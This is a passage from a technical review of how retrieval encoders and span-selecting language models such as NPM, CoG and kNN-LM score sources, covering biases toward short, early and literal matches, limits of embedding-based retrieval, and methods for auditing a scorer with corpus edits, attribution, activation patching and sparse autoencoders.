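If the passage about Saint Demetrius looks relevant, most readers will also infer that it ranked first because of its meaning or because it supports the answer. Whether that inference is reasonable depends on what retrieval encoders score highly. Researchers have mostly studied this in encoders that rank whole passages and in kNN-LM, which retrieves single tokens, so their results apply only partly to spans.

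### Short, early and literal matches

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested encoders that rank whole documents. The test documents were built from Re-DocRED, a collection of Wikipedia passages with labelled facts such as (Albert Einstein, educated at, University of Zurich). A template turns this fact into the question "Where was Albert Einstein educated?", whose answer is the University of Zurich.

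For each question, they made sure that exactly one sentence in the article (the evidence sentence) named both the subject and the answer. They could then rearrange the sentences to make pairs of documents that differed in one respect. Each test used 250 questions.

| Feature tested | Document with the feature | Document without it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Evidence sentence, then neutral sentences | A sentence that names the subject but not the answer, then the same neutral sentences |
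| Early position | Evidence sentence at the start | Evidence sentence at the end |
| Literal match | Short form of the subject's name, as in the question | Long form of the name |
| Brevity | Evidence sentence alone | Evidence sentence and the rest of the article |
| Repetition | Evidence sentence and two more that name the subject | Evidence sentence and two that don't |

They compared the scores with a paired t-test, which divides the average difference by its standard error to give t. With 250 pairs, a t above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. But a small difference that appears in nearly every pair also produces a large t, so the statistic doesn't show how often one document would outrank the other.

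The encoders gave higher scores to documents that were short, put the evidence first, used the question's exact wording or repeated the subject's name. The preference for exact wording had a t-statistic of 16.62 for Dragon+, one of the strongest encoders in the study. Most encoders also scored a document higher if it contained the answer, but this effect was often weaker than the others, and it was reversed for Contriever, which had learned without labelled search results. In every test except the one for the answer itself, both of the documents being compared contained the answer, so these preferences alone would not have produced a wrong answer.

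Fayyaz and colleagues then combined the features. In one pair of documents, for the question "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?", the first repeated the game's title twice and said the game had received mixed reviews, but didn't name the publisher. The other named the publisher in the middle of eight unrelated sentences about a town in Nigeria. Six encoders that represent each document with a single vector ranked the document with the answer higher in only 1 to 6 of the 250 pairs. ColBERT, which keeps a vector for every token, did so in 19, and ReasonIR-8B, a much larger encoder, in 20. The document without the answer therefore ranked higher in 92.0% to 99.6% of pairs, depending on the encoder.

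These figures show that a document can score highly without containing the answer. They don't estimate how often retrieval fails in an ordinary corpus, because the researchers designed the documents to mislead the encoders, and few real pages put a fact about a video game in a description of a town. A page mostly about the game is also arguably the more relevant of the two, even though it can't answer the question.

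In a further test, the researchers added a sentence with a false answer to the misleading document, for example naming Electronic Arts as the publisher instead of Ubisoft. Five of the six single-vector encoders ranked this document higher in all 250 pairs, and the sixth did so in 247. A model that copied its answer from the top document would display a real source that clearly states the wrong publisher.

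Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Masking or Mitigating?*, repeated the tests with six encoders and found significant preferences in 21 of 24 combinations of encoder and feature. Rewriting the questions with a language model cut the average t from 8.72 to 4.02, but partly by making the scores noisier. On the combined test, simple rewriting barely helped. The best result, 26%, came from one encoder when a language model wrote a hypothetical answer passage to use as the query. That language model had trained on the article the test documents came from, and without this training the result was 20%.

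### The same encoder with different training

In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) tested whether an encoder's preference for early text comes from its design or its training data. They trained eight models using four sets of questions. One set had answers only at the beginning of documents, one only in the middle and one only at the end, while the fourth mixed all three equally. Each set had about 41,000 examples with matching document lengths.

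All eight models scored highest when the answer was in the same part of the passage as the answers they were trained on. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the right document ranked nearer the top. On questions answered near the start of a passage, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.672 after training on early answers and 0.415 after training on late ones. On questions with the latest answers, it scored 0.407 after training on early answers and 0.702 after training on late ones. Training on a balanced mix of answer positions reduced sensitivity to position by 56–87%.

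Two encoders with the same design can rank the same passages differently because of where the answers appeared in their training passages. Readers can't see this from a displayed source, and they may not see it from good benchmark results either. On three standard datasets, the models trained on passages with early answers had the best average score, 0.393 compared with 0.345 for balanced training, because two of the datasets also put most of their evidence near the beginning.

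### From passages to spans

These results apply most directly to the filters that some span-selecting models use. CoG and FoSS narrow the corpus with DPR, which gives each passage a single vector, as do most of the encoders that Fayyaz and colleagues tested. They didn't test DPR, but if it has a similar bias toward short or early evidence, it could remove a good source before CoG scores any phrases. NPM's filter, BM25, matches words literally by design but doesn't account for where they appear in the passage.

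It is less clear whether the same preferences affect the ranking of spans. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that long documents score badly because unrelated sentences dilute the vector representing the whole text. NPM and CoG represent a span by the vectors of its first and last tokens, so distant sentences may matter less. Position could still have an effect, since the encoders take each token's position as input. The preference for literal matches seems most likely to carry over, because both models learn by matching identical strings, and the evidence from kNN-LM also supports this.

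### What the neighbours contribute

Just over half of kNN-LM's improvement over an ordinary language model can be reproduced without retrieving any text. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* replaced the datastore of nearly 150 million contexts with a trained table that holds one vector for each of 33,000 vocabulary entries. Perplexity fell from 21.75 for the ordinary model to 20.35 with the table, compared with 19.10 for the full system.

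The other half seemed to depend on the stored contexts, and larger random samples of the datastore kept improving the results. But the choice of vector mattered as much as the text. The full system uses vectors from the attention step of the network's last layer. Using vectors from that layer's final output instead, with the same corpus, raised perplexity to 21.10 and left only a quarter of the improvement.

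Approximate search did better than exact search in these experiments, especially with longer words and words that appear in many contexts. An earlier experiment found a similar benefit from compressing the stored vectors from 1,024 numbers to 512. A neighbour may therefore be useful without being the closest match, and a developer who makes the search more exact may get different sources and worse text.

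Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, tested how much kNN-LM relies on repeated wording. They found every run of eight or more tokens that appeared in both the datastore and the test text, then removed it from the datastore along with the text around it, about 200 tokens in all. The table gives the perplexity:

| Test text | Language model alone | kNN-LM | kNN-LM without the overlaps |
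|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 18.65 | 16.12 | 18.05 |
| Books | 50.95 | 43.93 | 44.97 |

Removing the overlaps eliminated about three quarters of the improvement on Wikipedia, but only 15% on books, where text repeats less. Much of the improvement on Wikipedia therefore came from passages that closely repeated the test text, although the removal also took out nearby sentences on the same topic, which may have helped for other reasons.

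Khandelwal and colleagues found that a model based on short runs of words gave almost no benefit. Their finding is compatible with the result above if the encoder is better at finding repeated passages than a model that looks only at the last few words.

In one example from the books, a biography of Napoleon describes theatres "thronged from pit to gallery". When kNN-LM predicts the last word, the closest stored context comes from a passage about a theatre "crowded from pit to", but the next word there is "dome". The correct word follows the sixth-closest context, which comes from a novel in which a storm of feeling sweeps "from stall to gallery". The novel is a good source for the idiom, but it has nothing to do with Napoleon and is no evidence about the theatres in the biography.

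Perplexity is an average over many tokens, so these results don't show why kNN-LM retrieved a particular context. The finding about the trained table also depends on mixing two predictions, which NPM doesn't do. Reliance on repeated text is more likely to apply to CoG, because its training examples consist of pieces that appear in more than one document.

### Results that no query can return

A model can display a weak source even when the corpus contains a better one, because the encoder may be unable to return the better source or the right combination of sources. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on the combinations that vectors of a fixed size can return.

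Suppose a corpus has $n$ documents, and for every possible set of $k$ documents there is a query that ranks those $k$ above all the others. Each document and query is a vector of $d$ numbers scaled to length 1, and every document in the chosen set must beat every other document by at least $2\gamma$. Then

$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d$$

The left side counts the possible sets. Queries for two different sets must rank at least one pair of documents in opposite orders, so their vectors must be at least $2\gamma$ apart. Only a limited number of vectors that far apart fit in $d$ dimensions. With $\gamma = 0.1$, being able to return any set of 2 documents out of a million requires vectors with at least 12 dimensions, and any set of 1,000 requires at least 3,296.

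The limit hardly matters for a model that needs only one top span. For a single result from NPM's 810 million tokens, the formula gives a minimum of 9 numbers. If the winning margin can be arbitrarily small, $2k + 1$ numbers are enough for any corpus, or 3 for a single result (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026, *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*).

It matters more for filters that return large sets. CoG's filter keeps 1,024 documents, and the same formula implies that a filter would need vectors of about 2,000 numbers to be able to return every possible set of that size. DPR's vectors have 768, so it cannot return some sets. Most of those sets would be useless collections of unrelated documents, though, and CoG needs only one good phrase from the set it retrieves.

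Encoders also fail on tasks well within the limit. Weller and colleagues wrote short documents about people's tastes and asked questions such as "Who likes apples?", each with two correct documents. In a version with only 46 documents, they adjusted the vectors directly and found that 12 numbers per vector were enough to retrieve both correct documents for every question. The best encoder they tested still found less than 60% of the correct documents in its top two results, though these encoders use vectors of 1,024 to 4,096 numbers. The theorem can't explain this failure, so the cause must lie in how the encoders process language or how they were trained.

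The training objective may be part of the problem. Bangachev and colleagues found that a softmax objective, the kind that NPM and CoG use, needed much longer vectors to separate right from wrong results than an objective that scores each pair separately. Using several vectors per document can also help. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Garg and Shiragur, 2026) describes relevance patterns that require exponentially large vectors if each document has only one, but vectors of manageable size if it has several.

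A scorer that uses plain dot products may also be unable to rank some spans first, whatever the query. If three spans have the single numbers 1, 2 and 3 as their vectors, a positive query gives the highest score to 3 and a negative query to 1, so the span at 2 can never score highest. In higher dimensions, the same is true of any vector surrounded by others. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* checked the vocabulary vectors of two language models and found none in this position. A phrase index has far more vectors in a similar space, so that result may not apply to it.

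*With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that widely used retrievers have blind spots for particular entities and that simple classifiers can predict these blind spots. If a span-selecting model had a blind spot for one church, it might display a passage about a different church with nothing to alert the reader.

### Switching off the phrase gate

Fountzoulas's experiment comes closest to testing span selection itself. The model writes words freely and occasionally inserts a phrase from its training corpus. A "gate" chooses among the candidate phrases by how closely each matches the model's hidden state, the vector that summarises the text so far. The gate measures this match by cosine, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths.

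Fountzoulas measured the model's text with nine statistics of surface form, such as the variety of words and the share of three-word sequences that never appear in the corpus. These combine into a score for distance from human writing, where human writing itself scores 1.0. The model's text scored 1.51 without copied phrases. With copied phrases covering 12–32% of the words, it scored between 1.14 and 1.21, and switching off the gate changed this by no more than chance. The source of the phrases had a much larger effect. Phrases from the model's own training corpus gave a score of 1.18, while the same amount of text from an unfamiliar corpus gave 1.46.

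The gate could still have changed every phrase without changing the average quality of the text. The statistics also don't measure truth or coherence, so they wouldn't show an improvement if the gate chose more accurate phrases. The paper doesn't explain how the program chose phrases with the gate off, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

Fountzoulas's experiment tests copied phrases, unlike the work on passages and single tokens, but its model is very small and its gate is much simpler than the trained encoders of NPM or CoG. Cao and colleagues switched off phrase retrieval entirely, which tests whether the phrases help but not whether the ranking does. Fountzoulas's result is a reason to test the ranking on a larger model, by replacing the top-ranked phrase with another candidate and checking whether the text gets worse.

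### Sorting the inferences

Only some inferences from a displayed span are safe. Anyone with access to the corpus and the encoder can test some of the uncertain ones.

| Inference | Status | Reason or test |
|---|---|---|
| The text was in the corpus | Licensed | The model copied it from there |
| The text passed the filters | Licensed | The encoder scores only what the filters let through |
| The encoder gave the span a high score | Licensed | The model selects spans by score |
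| The passage supports the answer | Unlicensed | Passages without the answer can outrank passages with it |
| The span ranked first because of its meaning | Unlicensed | Length, position and shared wording also affect scores |
| The corpus had no better source | Unlicensed | Filters, search errors and the encoder's limits can hide one |
| A particular feature raised the score | Testable | Change only that feature and score the span again |
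| The answer depended on this passage | Testable | Remove the passage and repeat the query |
| The search missed a higher-scoring span | Testable | Run an exact search of the whole corpus |

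## How can the scorer be audited?

To find out why the passage about Saint Demetrius ranked first, an auditor can change the corpus or the text, run the query again and compare the results, or open up the encoder and measure how its parts contributed to a score. The methods answer different questions:

| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| Did the answer need this source? | Delete, duplicate or replace an occurrence in the corpus |
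| Which surrounding words mattered? | Edit the text around the span and keep the span |
| How does the score divide among words? | Token-pair attribution |
| Which part of the encoder did the work? | Activation patching |
| What do the vectors represent? | Sparse autoencoders and vocabulary projection |

### Changing the corpus

Corpus experiments on NPM are cheap because, as Min and colleagues showed with Wikipedia, they need no retraining. An auditor who has logged the score of every occurrence can even calculate some results in advance. In the earlier invented example, "Thessaloniki" beats "Athens" by 9 to 7 with the help of two passages:

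| Corpus | "Thessaloniki" | "Athens" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 + 4 = 9 | 7 | Thessaloniki |
| Without the passage worth 5 | 4 | 7 | Athens |
| With a second copy of the passage worth 5 in place of the one worth 4 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 7 | Thessaloniki |
| With a second copy of the Athens passage | 5 + 4 = 9 | 7 + 7 = 14 | Athens |

The deletion shows that the answer depended on the passage worth 5. The replacement shows that it depended on a second occurrence, but not on that particular one. The extra Athens passage changes the answer without adding any information, because each copy adds to its answer's score in NPM. CoG scores each occurrence separately, so a duplicate would only tie with the original, and CoG would output the same phrase if it always took the top-scoring candidate.

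When an answer has more sources than it needs, no single deletion will change it, so the auditor also has to delete occurrences in groups.

The result also depends on how the auditor deletes the span. Removing the whole passage also removes any rival spans in it, while removing only the span's index entries leaves everything else in place. If a filter selects passages before scoring, deleting one passage lets another in. An auditor can freeze the filter's selection to test the scorer alone, or rerun the filter to test the whole system, and the two tests may give different results.

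### Editing the text around a span

To find out what made a source score well, an auditor can keep the span, edit the words around it and run the passage through the encoder again. Fayyaz and colleagues did something similar with whole documents. The two versions should differ in only one respect, which is hard to achieve because adding a word also makes the text longer.

*Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* (Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff, 2024) controls for passage length by adding a filler word to the comparison text. The paper tests TAS-B, an encoder that gives each passage a single vector. For the query "average snowfall nyc", "snowfall" was added to the end of one copy of a passage and "a" to the end of another. Any difference in score then came from the choice of word and not from the length.

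An encoder that rewards matching words should give the copy with the extra "snowfall" a higher score, and TAS-B usually does. But in a follow-up study, *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, van Marken and Petcu (2025) kept adding copies of the query word. Going from one added copy to two lowered the score in about 8% of cases, and going from ten to eleven lowered it in 39%. Few real passages repeat a word that many times at the end, but even at 8%, an auditor can't assume that a repeated word raised a particular passage's score without testing it.

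An edit can also fail to change anything. Chen and colleagues' second test replaced a query word in the passage with filler, but only about 10% of the passages contained the word. The rest stayed the same, so van Marken and Petcu dropped the test.

### Dividing a score among pairs of words

Testing every word by editing would take a separate run for each word, and many more for combinations. Token-pair attribution instead starts from the score and divides it up. Suppose that the query's vector is a sum of contributions from its tokens, $\mathbf{q} = \sum_i \mathbf{q}_i$, and the passage's vector is a sum of contributions from its own, $\mathbf{p} = \sum_j \mathbf{p}_j$. A dot product of sums expands in the same way as a product of brackets in ordinary algebra:

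$$\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{p} = \Big(\sum_i \mathbf{q}_i\Big) \cdot \Big(\sum_j \mathbf{p}_j\Big) = \sum_i \sum_j \mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{p}_j$$

Each term on the right belongs to one query token and one passage token. Here is an example with invented vectors:

| | "Demetrius" (2, 1) | "patron" (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| "Demetrios" (2, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| "located" (1, 1) | 3 | 1 |

The query's contributions add up to (3, 1) and the passage's to (2, 2). The dot product of these totals is 8, which is also the sum of the four entries in the table.

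NPM's scaling constant affects every entry equally, but NPM also applies an exponential, so the table's entries would add up to the similarity and not to the final score. An auditor would also need two tables, one for the start of the span and one for the end.

The expansion is exact, but the earlier step of deciding how much of each vector to credit to each token is approximate, because every Transformer layer mixes the tokens together. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) carries a separate contribution for each input token through all the layers. Attention adds up vectors from different tokens, so their contributions stay separate as long as the attention weights are treated as fixed, even though the tokens helped determine those weights. The network also adds constants that come from no token, and DecompX divides these among the tokens by a formula.

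The network's activation functions are harder to handle because they aren't straight lines, so they can't be applied to each contribution separately. DecompX replaces each one with a line through the origin that gives the correct output for the actual input. The contributions still add up to the true vector, but they can be misleading. For example, an activation function might leave positive numbers alone and turn negative numbers into 0. If one token contributes 3 and another −4, the input is −1 and the output is 0. The line is therefore flat, and both tokens get a contribution of 0, even though the output would have been 3 without the second token.

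Fayyaz and colleagues used DecompX to draw heatmaps of token pairs and examined 60 failed retrievals. One heatmap showed a weak match between "esteban" and "estevao", two spellings of the same name. They treated such patterns as hypotheses, then ran controlled tests.

BiLRP also attributes the score to token pairs, but it starts from the score and passes it backwards through the network, from pairs of units in one layer to pairs in the layer below (*Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, 2020). In *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, Vasileiou and Eberle (2024) adapted it to Transformers by treating the attention weights and the divisor in each normalisation step as constants. They don't assign the network's added constants to any token, so the pairs' contributions may not quite add up to the score.

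Integrated Jacobians begin with a blank input, such as a row of padding tokens, and change it into the real text in small steps. At each step, the method records how sensitive the encoder's output is to each part of its input. Let $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ be the two texts as the encoder receives them, $\mathbf{r}_a$ and $\mathbf{r}_b$ the blank inputs, and $\mathbf{J}_a$ and $\mathbf{J}_b$ the average sensitivities along the way. The score is then

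$$f(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = \sum_{ij} (\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{r}_a)_i \, (\mathbf{J}_a^{\top} \mathbf{J}_b)_{ij} \, (\mathbf{b} - \mathbf{r}_b)_j$$

Adding up the terms for each pair of tokens gives a table like the one for "Demetrios". The formula is exact if the steps are infinitely small. In *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) measured the error with a finite number of steps for encoders that process both texts with the same network. When they divided their best encoder's score among the vectors at the ninth layer, 50 steps were enough to bring the average error down to 0.005. At the seventh layer, it took 1,000 steps to reach an error of 0.002, and at the earliest layers the error had not begun to settle after 2,500 steps.

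The formula also requires a blank input that scores zero against every text. To get one, Möller and colleagues shifted all the vectors and retrained the encoder, which lowered its correlation with human similarity ratings from 0.876 to 0.859. The formula therefore gives an exact account of the retrained encoder, which differs slightly from the original. A survey, *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), describes an approximate version for unmodified encoders. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) applies this version to encoders that match text with images.

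The largest entries in such a table can be a poor guide to the total score. Across 1,000 sentence pairs, Möller and colleagues found that the top 5% of token pairs added up to 77% of the score on average, with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. The spread is so wide because many token pairs contribute negatively and cancel out others. They had to include at least 78% of the token pairs to get reliably close to the score.

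An example from *Beyond the Final Embedding* (2026) shows why the number of tokens removed matters. The paper's method scores stored memories against a query partly token by token. Removing the contributions of six query tokens moved the relevant memory from first place to 32nd, but removing only the contribution of "progress" left it in first place. The test subtracted contributions from the scores without encoding the text again, so it doesn't show how the ranking would change if the user left those words out of the query.

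### Finding the part of the encoder that responds

A table of token pairs might show that "Demetrios" matched "Demetrius", but not how the encoder matched them. Activation patching looks for the parts of the network responsible. Chen and colleagues applied it to the attention heads of TAS-B. An attention head is a small unit that passes information between tokens, and TAS-B has 72 of them, 12 in each of its six layers. With the snowfall passages, the procedure was as follows:

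1. Encode the passage with the extra "snowfall" and store the output of every head.
2. Encode the passage with the filler word and record its score.
3. Encode the filler passage again, but replace the output of one head with the stored version.

The effect of the head is the share of the difference in score that it restores:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{filler}}}{s_{\text{snowfall}} - s_{\text{filler}}}$$

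If the filler passage scores 10, the snowfall passage 12 and the patched passage 11.5, the effect is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75.

Chen and colleagues found that four heads could restore the whole effect. Two of them, in the first two layers, mainly linked copies of the same word. Switching off all four heads reduced performance considerably. But the heads mattered only for passages that already ranked highly and had almost no effect on the lowest-ranked 10%.

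When van Marken and Petcu repeated the experiment, they found that the original code had put the filler word in the wrong place. After they corrected it, three of the four heads remained. The main finding held up, but the list of heads had depended partly on the filler word's position. The three heads also had a negative effect when the extra query word came at the start of the passage instead of the end.

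The effect may be less concentrated in other cases. In *MechIR*, Parry, Chen and colleagues (2025) released a software package for patching retrieval models and tried it on 1,000 texts. In a model that encodes the query and the passage separately, as NPM and CoG do, no single head responded strongly to an added query word. In a cross-encoder, which processes the two together, several heads did. Chen and colleagues' earlier study might have found a more concentrated effect because it used only the 100 queries whose scores changed most.

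Patching is slow because it needs a separate run for each head and each pair of texts. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026) uses a faster method based on gradients and finds many of the same "matching heads" as earlier work. *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models* (2025) extends patching to other languages and to the effect of document length.

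### Naming what the vectors contain

Knowing which head responded still doesn't tell a reader what the vectors represent. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a vector $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_j c_j \mathbf{w}_j$$

Each $\mathbf{w}_j$ is a direction called a feature, $c_j$ is its strength, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. Most of the strengths are zero. A language model reads the texts in which each feature is strongest and writes a label for that feature.

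In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the vectors that the encoder SimLM produced for 8.8 million web passages. The reconstructed vectors kept 80% of SimLM's retrieval quality on one standard measure with about 32 active features per vector, and 90% with 128. But the features were less coherent when more were active. GPT-4.1 mini, shown nine passages that shared a feature and one that didn't, picked out the odd one 86% of the time with 32 active features and 76% with 128.

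They also gave people a query, two passages and the labelled features of each, and asked which passage SimLM had ranked higher. People answered correctly 90% to 94% of the time, though they could have based some answers on the passages alone. In one version of the task, SimLM had placed an irrelevant passage in its top 1,000 and left out the relevant one, so judging by relevance should have given the wrong answer. People still answered correctly 92% of the time, which suggests that the labels helped.

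In *Xetrieval*, Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether features affect the score by removing them from a passage's vector. In one of their examples, a query about Karl Marx's account of profit and a passage by Marx share features for wage labour, surplus value, and the distribution of income. The last two were not active in the passage's own vector, only in extra vectors that approximate a summary of the passage, a statement of its purpose, and questions it answers. These two features could therefore describe the topic well without having affected the original score.

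To check, Cai and colleagues removed the shared features from the original vectors. Similarity fell on all seven datasets, and on average it fell further than when they removed the same number of features found by a standard sparse autoencoder. Removing features that the passage didn't share with the query raised similarity. This is good evidence that the shared features mattered as a group, but it doesn't confirm that each feature's label is correct.

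A label can also describe what activates a feature without describing what the feature does. *From Input to Output* (2026) compared the two for 215 language model features and found that they differed in meaning for 70.7% of them. One feature responded to the idea of progress but promoted British spelling and usage. Features of retrieval encoders may behave differently, but an auditor should test a feature's effect on the ranking before relying on its label.

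Vocabulary projection needs no extra network. Many retrieval encoders were first trained to predict missing words, and the step that turned their vectors into word probabilities is still available. *What Are You Token About?* (2022) applies this kind of step to the vectors of retrieval encoders to produce a ranked list of words for each query or passage. For the query about Hagios Demetrios, the list might include "church" and "Greece". A word that ranks high for both the query and the passage is a clue to what matched, which the auditor can test with an edit.

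### A worked audit

Suppose an auditor wants to know why NPM answered "Thessaloniki" to "Hagios Demetrios is located in ___". The source that Min and colleagues quote calls Demetrius the city's patron saint. The source's score might have come from the name it shares with the query or from the relation between the saint and the city. The auditor also wants to know whether a statement of the church's location would have scored higher. This audit is hypothetical, and all its scores are invented.

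Assume that the search finds one occurrence of each city and that the start and end similarities add up to 20 for "Thessaloniki" and 16 for "Athens". Removing the Demetrius passage changes the answer to "Athens", so the answer needed that passage. The auditor then edits the passage, keeps "Thessaloniki" at the end, and gets these scores:

| Saint named in the passage | Words before "Thessaloniki" | Score |
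|---|---|---|
| Demetrius | the patron saint of | 20 |
| Demetrius | a saint depicted in | 18 |
| Demetrius | whose church stands in | 19 |
| Nicholas | the patron saint of | 13 |
| Nicholas | a saint depicted in | 12 |

Changing the name lowers the score by 6 or 7 points, and "Athens" wins. Removing the patronage lowers it by only 1 or 2, and with the original name, "Thessaloniki" still wins. The statement of location scores 19, slightly less than the original, so the scorer doesn't give a higher score to the passage that answers the question.

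The name could have affected the score because the encoder matches the name in the query with the name in the passage, or because it learned in training to associate Demetrius with Thessaloniki. To test this, the auditor changes the name to Nicholas in both the query and the passage. Matching is the better explanation if the score stays near 20, say at 19, and the learned association is the better one if the score falls to about 13.

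The choice between the cities also depends on the Athens passage. When the auditor adds "Hagios Demetrios" to that passage, its score rises from 16 to 21 and "Athens" outscores "Thessaloniki". The shared name meets Lipton's condition for explaining a contrast because it raised the score of "Thessaloniki" and had no counterpart in the original Athens passage.

The auditor can check the edits against token-pair attribution. The two methods agree if the pairs that link the two mentions of the name add up to about 7. If those pairs add up to only 2, changing the name probably also affected how the encoder represented other words. The auditor could then patch heads from the original passage into the Nicholas version. If patching one head raised the score from 13 to 17, it would restore 4 of the 7 points, or 57%. The two names would need the same number of tokens so that the positions lined up.

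Nicholas is a common saint's name, and another replacement might give a different result, so the auditor should try several. If the results agreed, the audit would support the explanation that NPM chose "Thessaloniki" over "Athens" mainly because the passage about Thessaloniki repeated the church's name. The displayed passage could not provide that explanation by itself.

### One answer and many

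This explanation would apply to one query, two passages and one version of the encoder. It would not show that shared names usually decide NPM's answers. The auditor would have to repeat the edits on many queries to show that, and the results would apply only to queries like those in the sample. Chen and colleagues chose the 100 most sensitive queries from a set of about 6,800. That is a sensible way to locate a mechanism, but it doesn't show how much the mechanism matters for a typical query.

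A random sample can support a more general claim. If a scorer went wrong on 1% of queries, a random sample of 300 would include at least one error about 95% of the time. So an auditor who checks 300 random queries and finds no errors has good evidence that the error rate is below about 1%, at least for that corpus and that kind of query.

A general result doesn't settle a particular case, however. An encoder may usually reward an extra query word and still penalise it in the passage that a user is looking at. The two kinds of audit therefore certify different things:

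| Method | For one answer | Across many queries |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus changes | Whether the answer needed this source | How often answers depend on the source on display |
| Text edits | Which changes would have reversed this ranking | The average effect of a feature, and how often it fails |
| Token-pair attribution | How this similarity divides under the method's rules | Which kinds of words usually contribute most |
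| Activation patching | Which heads account for this difference in score | Which heads usually respond to this kind of change |
| Feature labels | Which labelled features the query and passage share | How well the labels predict rankings |

Both kinds of audit can go out of date. A new passage in the corpus can change which span scores highest, even if the scorer stays the same. Retraining the encoder changes the scorer itself, so the auditor would have to repeat the tests.

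### Checking the methods themselves

Critics can object that these methods only replace one explanation with another. If a displayed source needs validation, so do a heatmap of token pairs and the test used to validate it. Shanklin and colleagues showed that accepted tests of faithfulness can disagree, which makes the problem worse.

The objection is weaker against corpus changes and text edits, because these run the actual scorer instead of describing it. If the answer changes when the auditor deletes a passage, that change is a fact about the model. The auditor can still misinterpret it or make a mistake in the code, as the misplaced filler word shows. The auditor can catch such mistakes by running the same edits on a model where the right result is known. For example, the scorer in *Generation with Dynamic Vocabulary* ignores a phrase's context, so if editing the surrounding sentence appears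 to change the phrase's score, there is a mistake in the audit.

Token-pair attribution needs more validation than checking that the pairs add up to the score. Giving each of the four pairs in the "Demetrios" example a value of 2 would also produce a total of 8. As a better test, Vasileiou and Eberle trained an encoder to count the nouns that two sentences shared, so they knew which token pairs should matter. On new sentences, the encoder's scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the true counts. They then measured how closely each method's table matched the true pairs, with 1 as a perfect match. BiLRP scored 0.81, a simpler gradient-based method scored 0.62, and directly comparing the token vectors scored 0.67. BiLRP can therefore recover a simple rule, though it might do worse on an encoder that combines many rules.

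Researchers can't check a feature label against a known answer, because nobody knows in advance which features an encoder uses, but they can test what the label predicts. Park and colleagues compared people's predictions with SimLM's actual rankings. Cai and colleagues used an untrained sparse autoencoder as a control, and its labels were worse at predicting which texts would activate a feature. For patching, the best available checks are to switch off the heads it identifies and to see whether a different method finds the same heads. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than a known answer, because both methods could share a mistake.

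The regress can therefore stop at a testable prediction about the scorer. The explanation "the shared name raised the score" implies that changing the name will lower the score. A label such as "Byzantine churches" gives no prediction about the ranking until someone specifies what should happen when the feature is removed. Testing either prediction requires access to the system. Cai and colleagues note that their method can't be applied directly to a service that returns only rankings or scores, and patching also requires access to the network's internals. A user who can see only the answer and its source can't run any of these tests.

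## Can the scorer be made readable instead?

Auditing a trained encoder takes repeated experiments because nobody can read the rule inside it. Some researchers have instead built language models and search systems with rules that a person can follow, so anyone with the corpus can recalculate a choice without testing a network. However, most of these designs still contain a learned step, and the most readable ones are usually less accurate.

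### Counting what follows the longest match

An n-gram is a run of n tokens. A traditional n-gram model takes the last few tokens of the prompt, finds them in a corpus and counts what came next. These models rarely used runs of more than five tokens, because a table of all the longer ones would have been too large. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, removed this limit with the kind of alphabetical index that OLMoTrace also uses. Their model predicts each token in three steps:

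1. Find the longest suffix of the prompt (the longest run of tokens at its end) that occurs anywhere in the corpus.
2. Count the occurrences of that suffix, and how often each token follows it.
3. Divide each token's count by the number of occurrences to get its probability.

If $s$ is the longest suffix found, the probability of the token $w$ is

$$P(w \mid \text{prompt}) = \frac{\mathrm{count}(s\,w)}{\mathrm{count}(s)}$$

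Suppose that the prompt is "The church of Hagios Demetrios is located in", that each word is one token, and that the corpus gives these invented counts:

| Suffix | Occurrences | Followed by "Thessaloniki" | Followed by "Athens" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagios Demetrios is located in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Demetrios is located in | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| is located in | 9,000 | 20 | 60 |

The model uses the second row, so "Thessaloniki" gets a probability of 0.75 and "Athens" 0.25. A model limited to the previous three words would have used the third row and given "Athens" the higher probability.

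Here the sources and the rule together explain why the model chose one city rather than the other. Three of the four matching sentences continue with "Thessaloniki" and only one with "Athens". This satisfies Lipton's condition, because the two extra "Thessaloniki" matches have no counterpart for "Athens". The three "Thessaloniki" sentences count equally, so there is no preference among them to explain. A reader can also work out what would have changed the answer. Deleting two of those three sentences would produce a tie. Adding one sentence that says "Hagios Demetrios is located in Athens" would give "Athens" a probability of 1, because the model would then use only that longer match.

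If the three sentences were about a restaurant called Demetrios, the explanation would be just as accurate, but the sentences would not be evidence about the church. The reader would be able to see that the model had matched four words and ignored "church".

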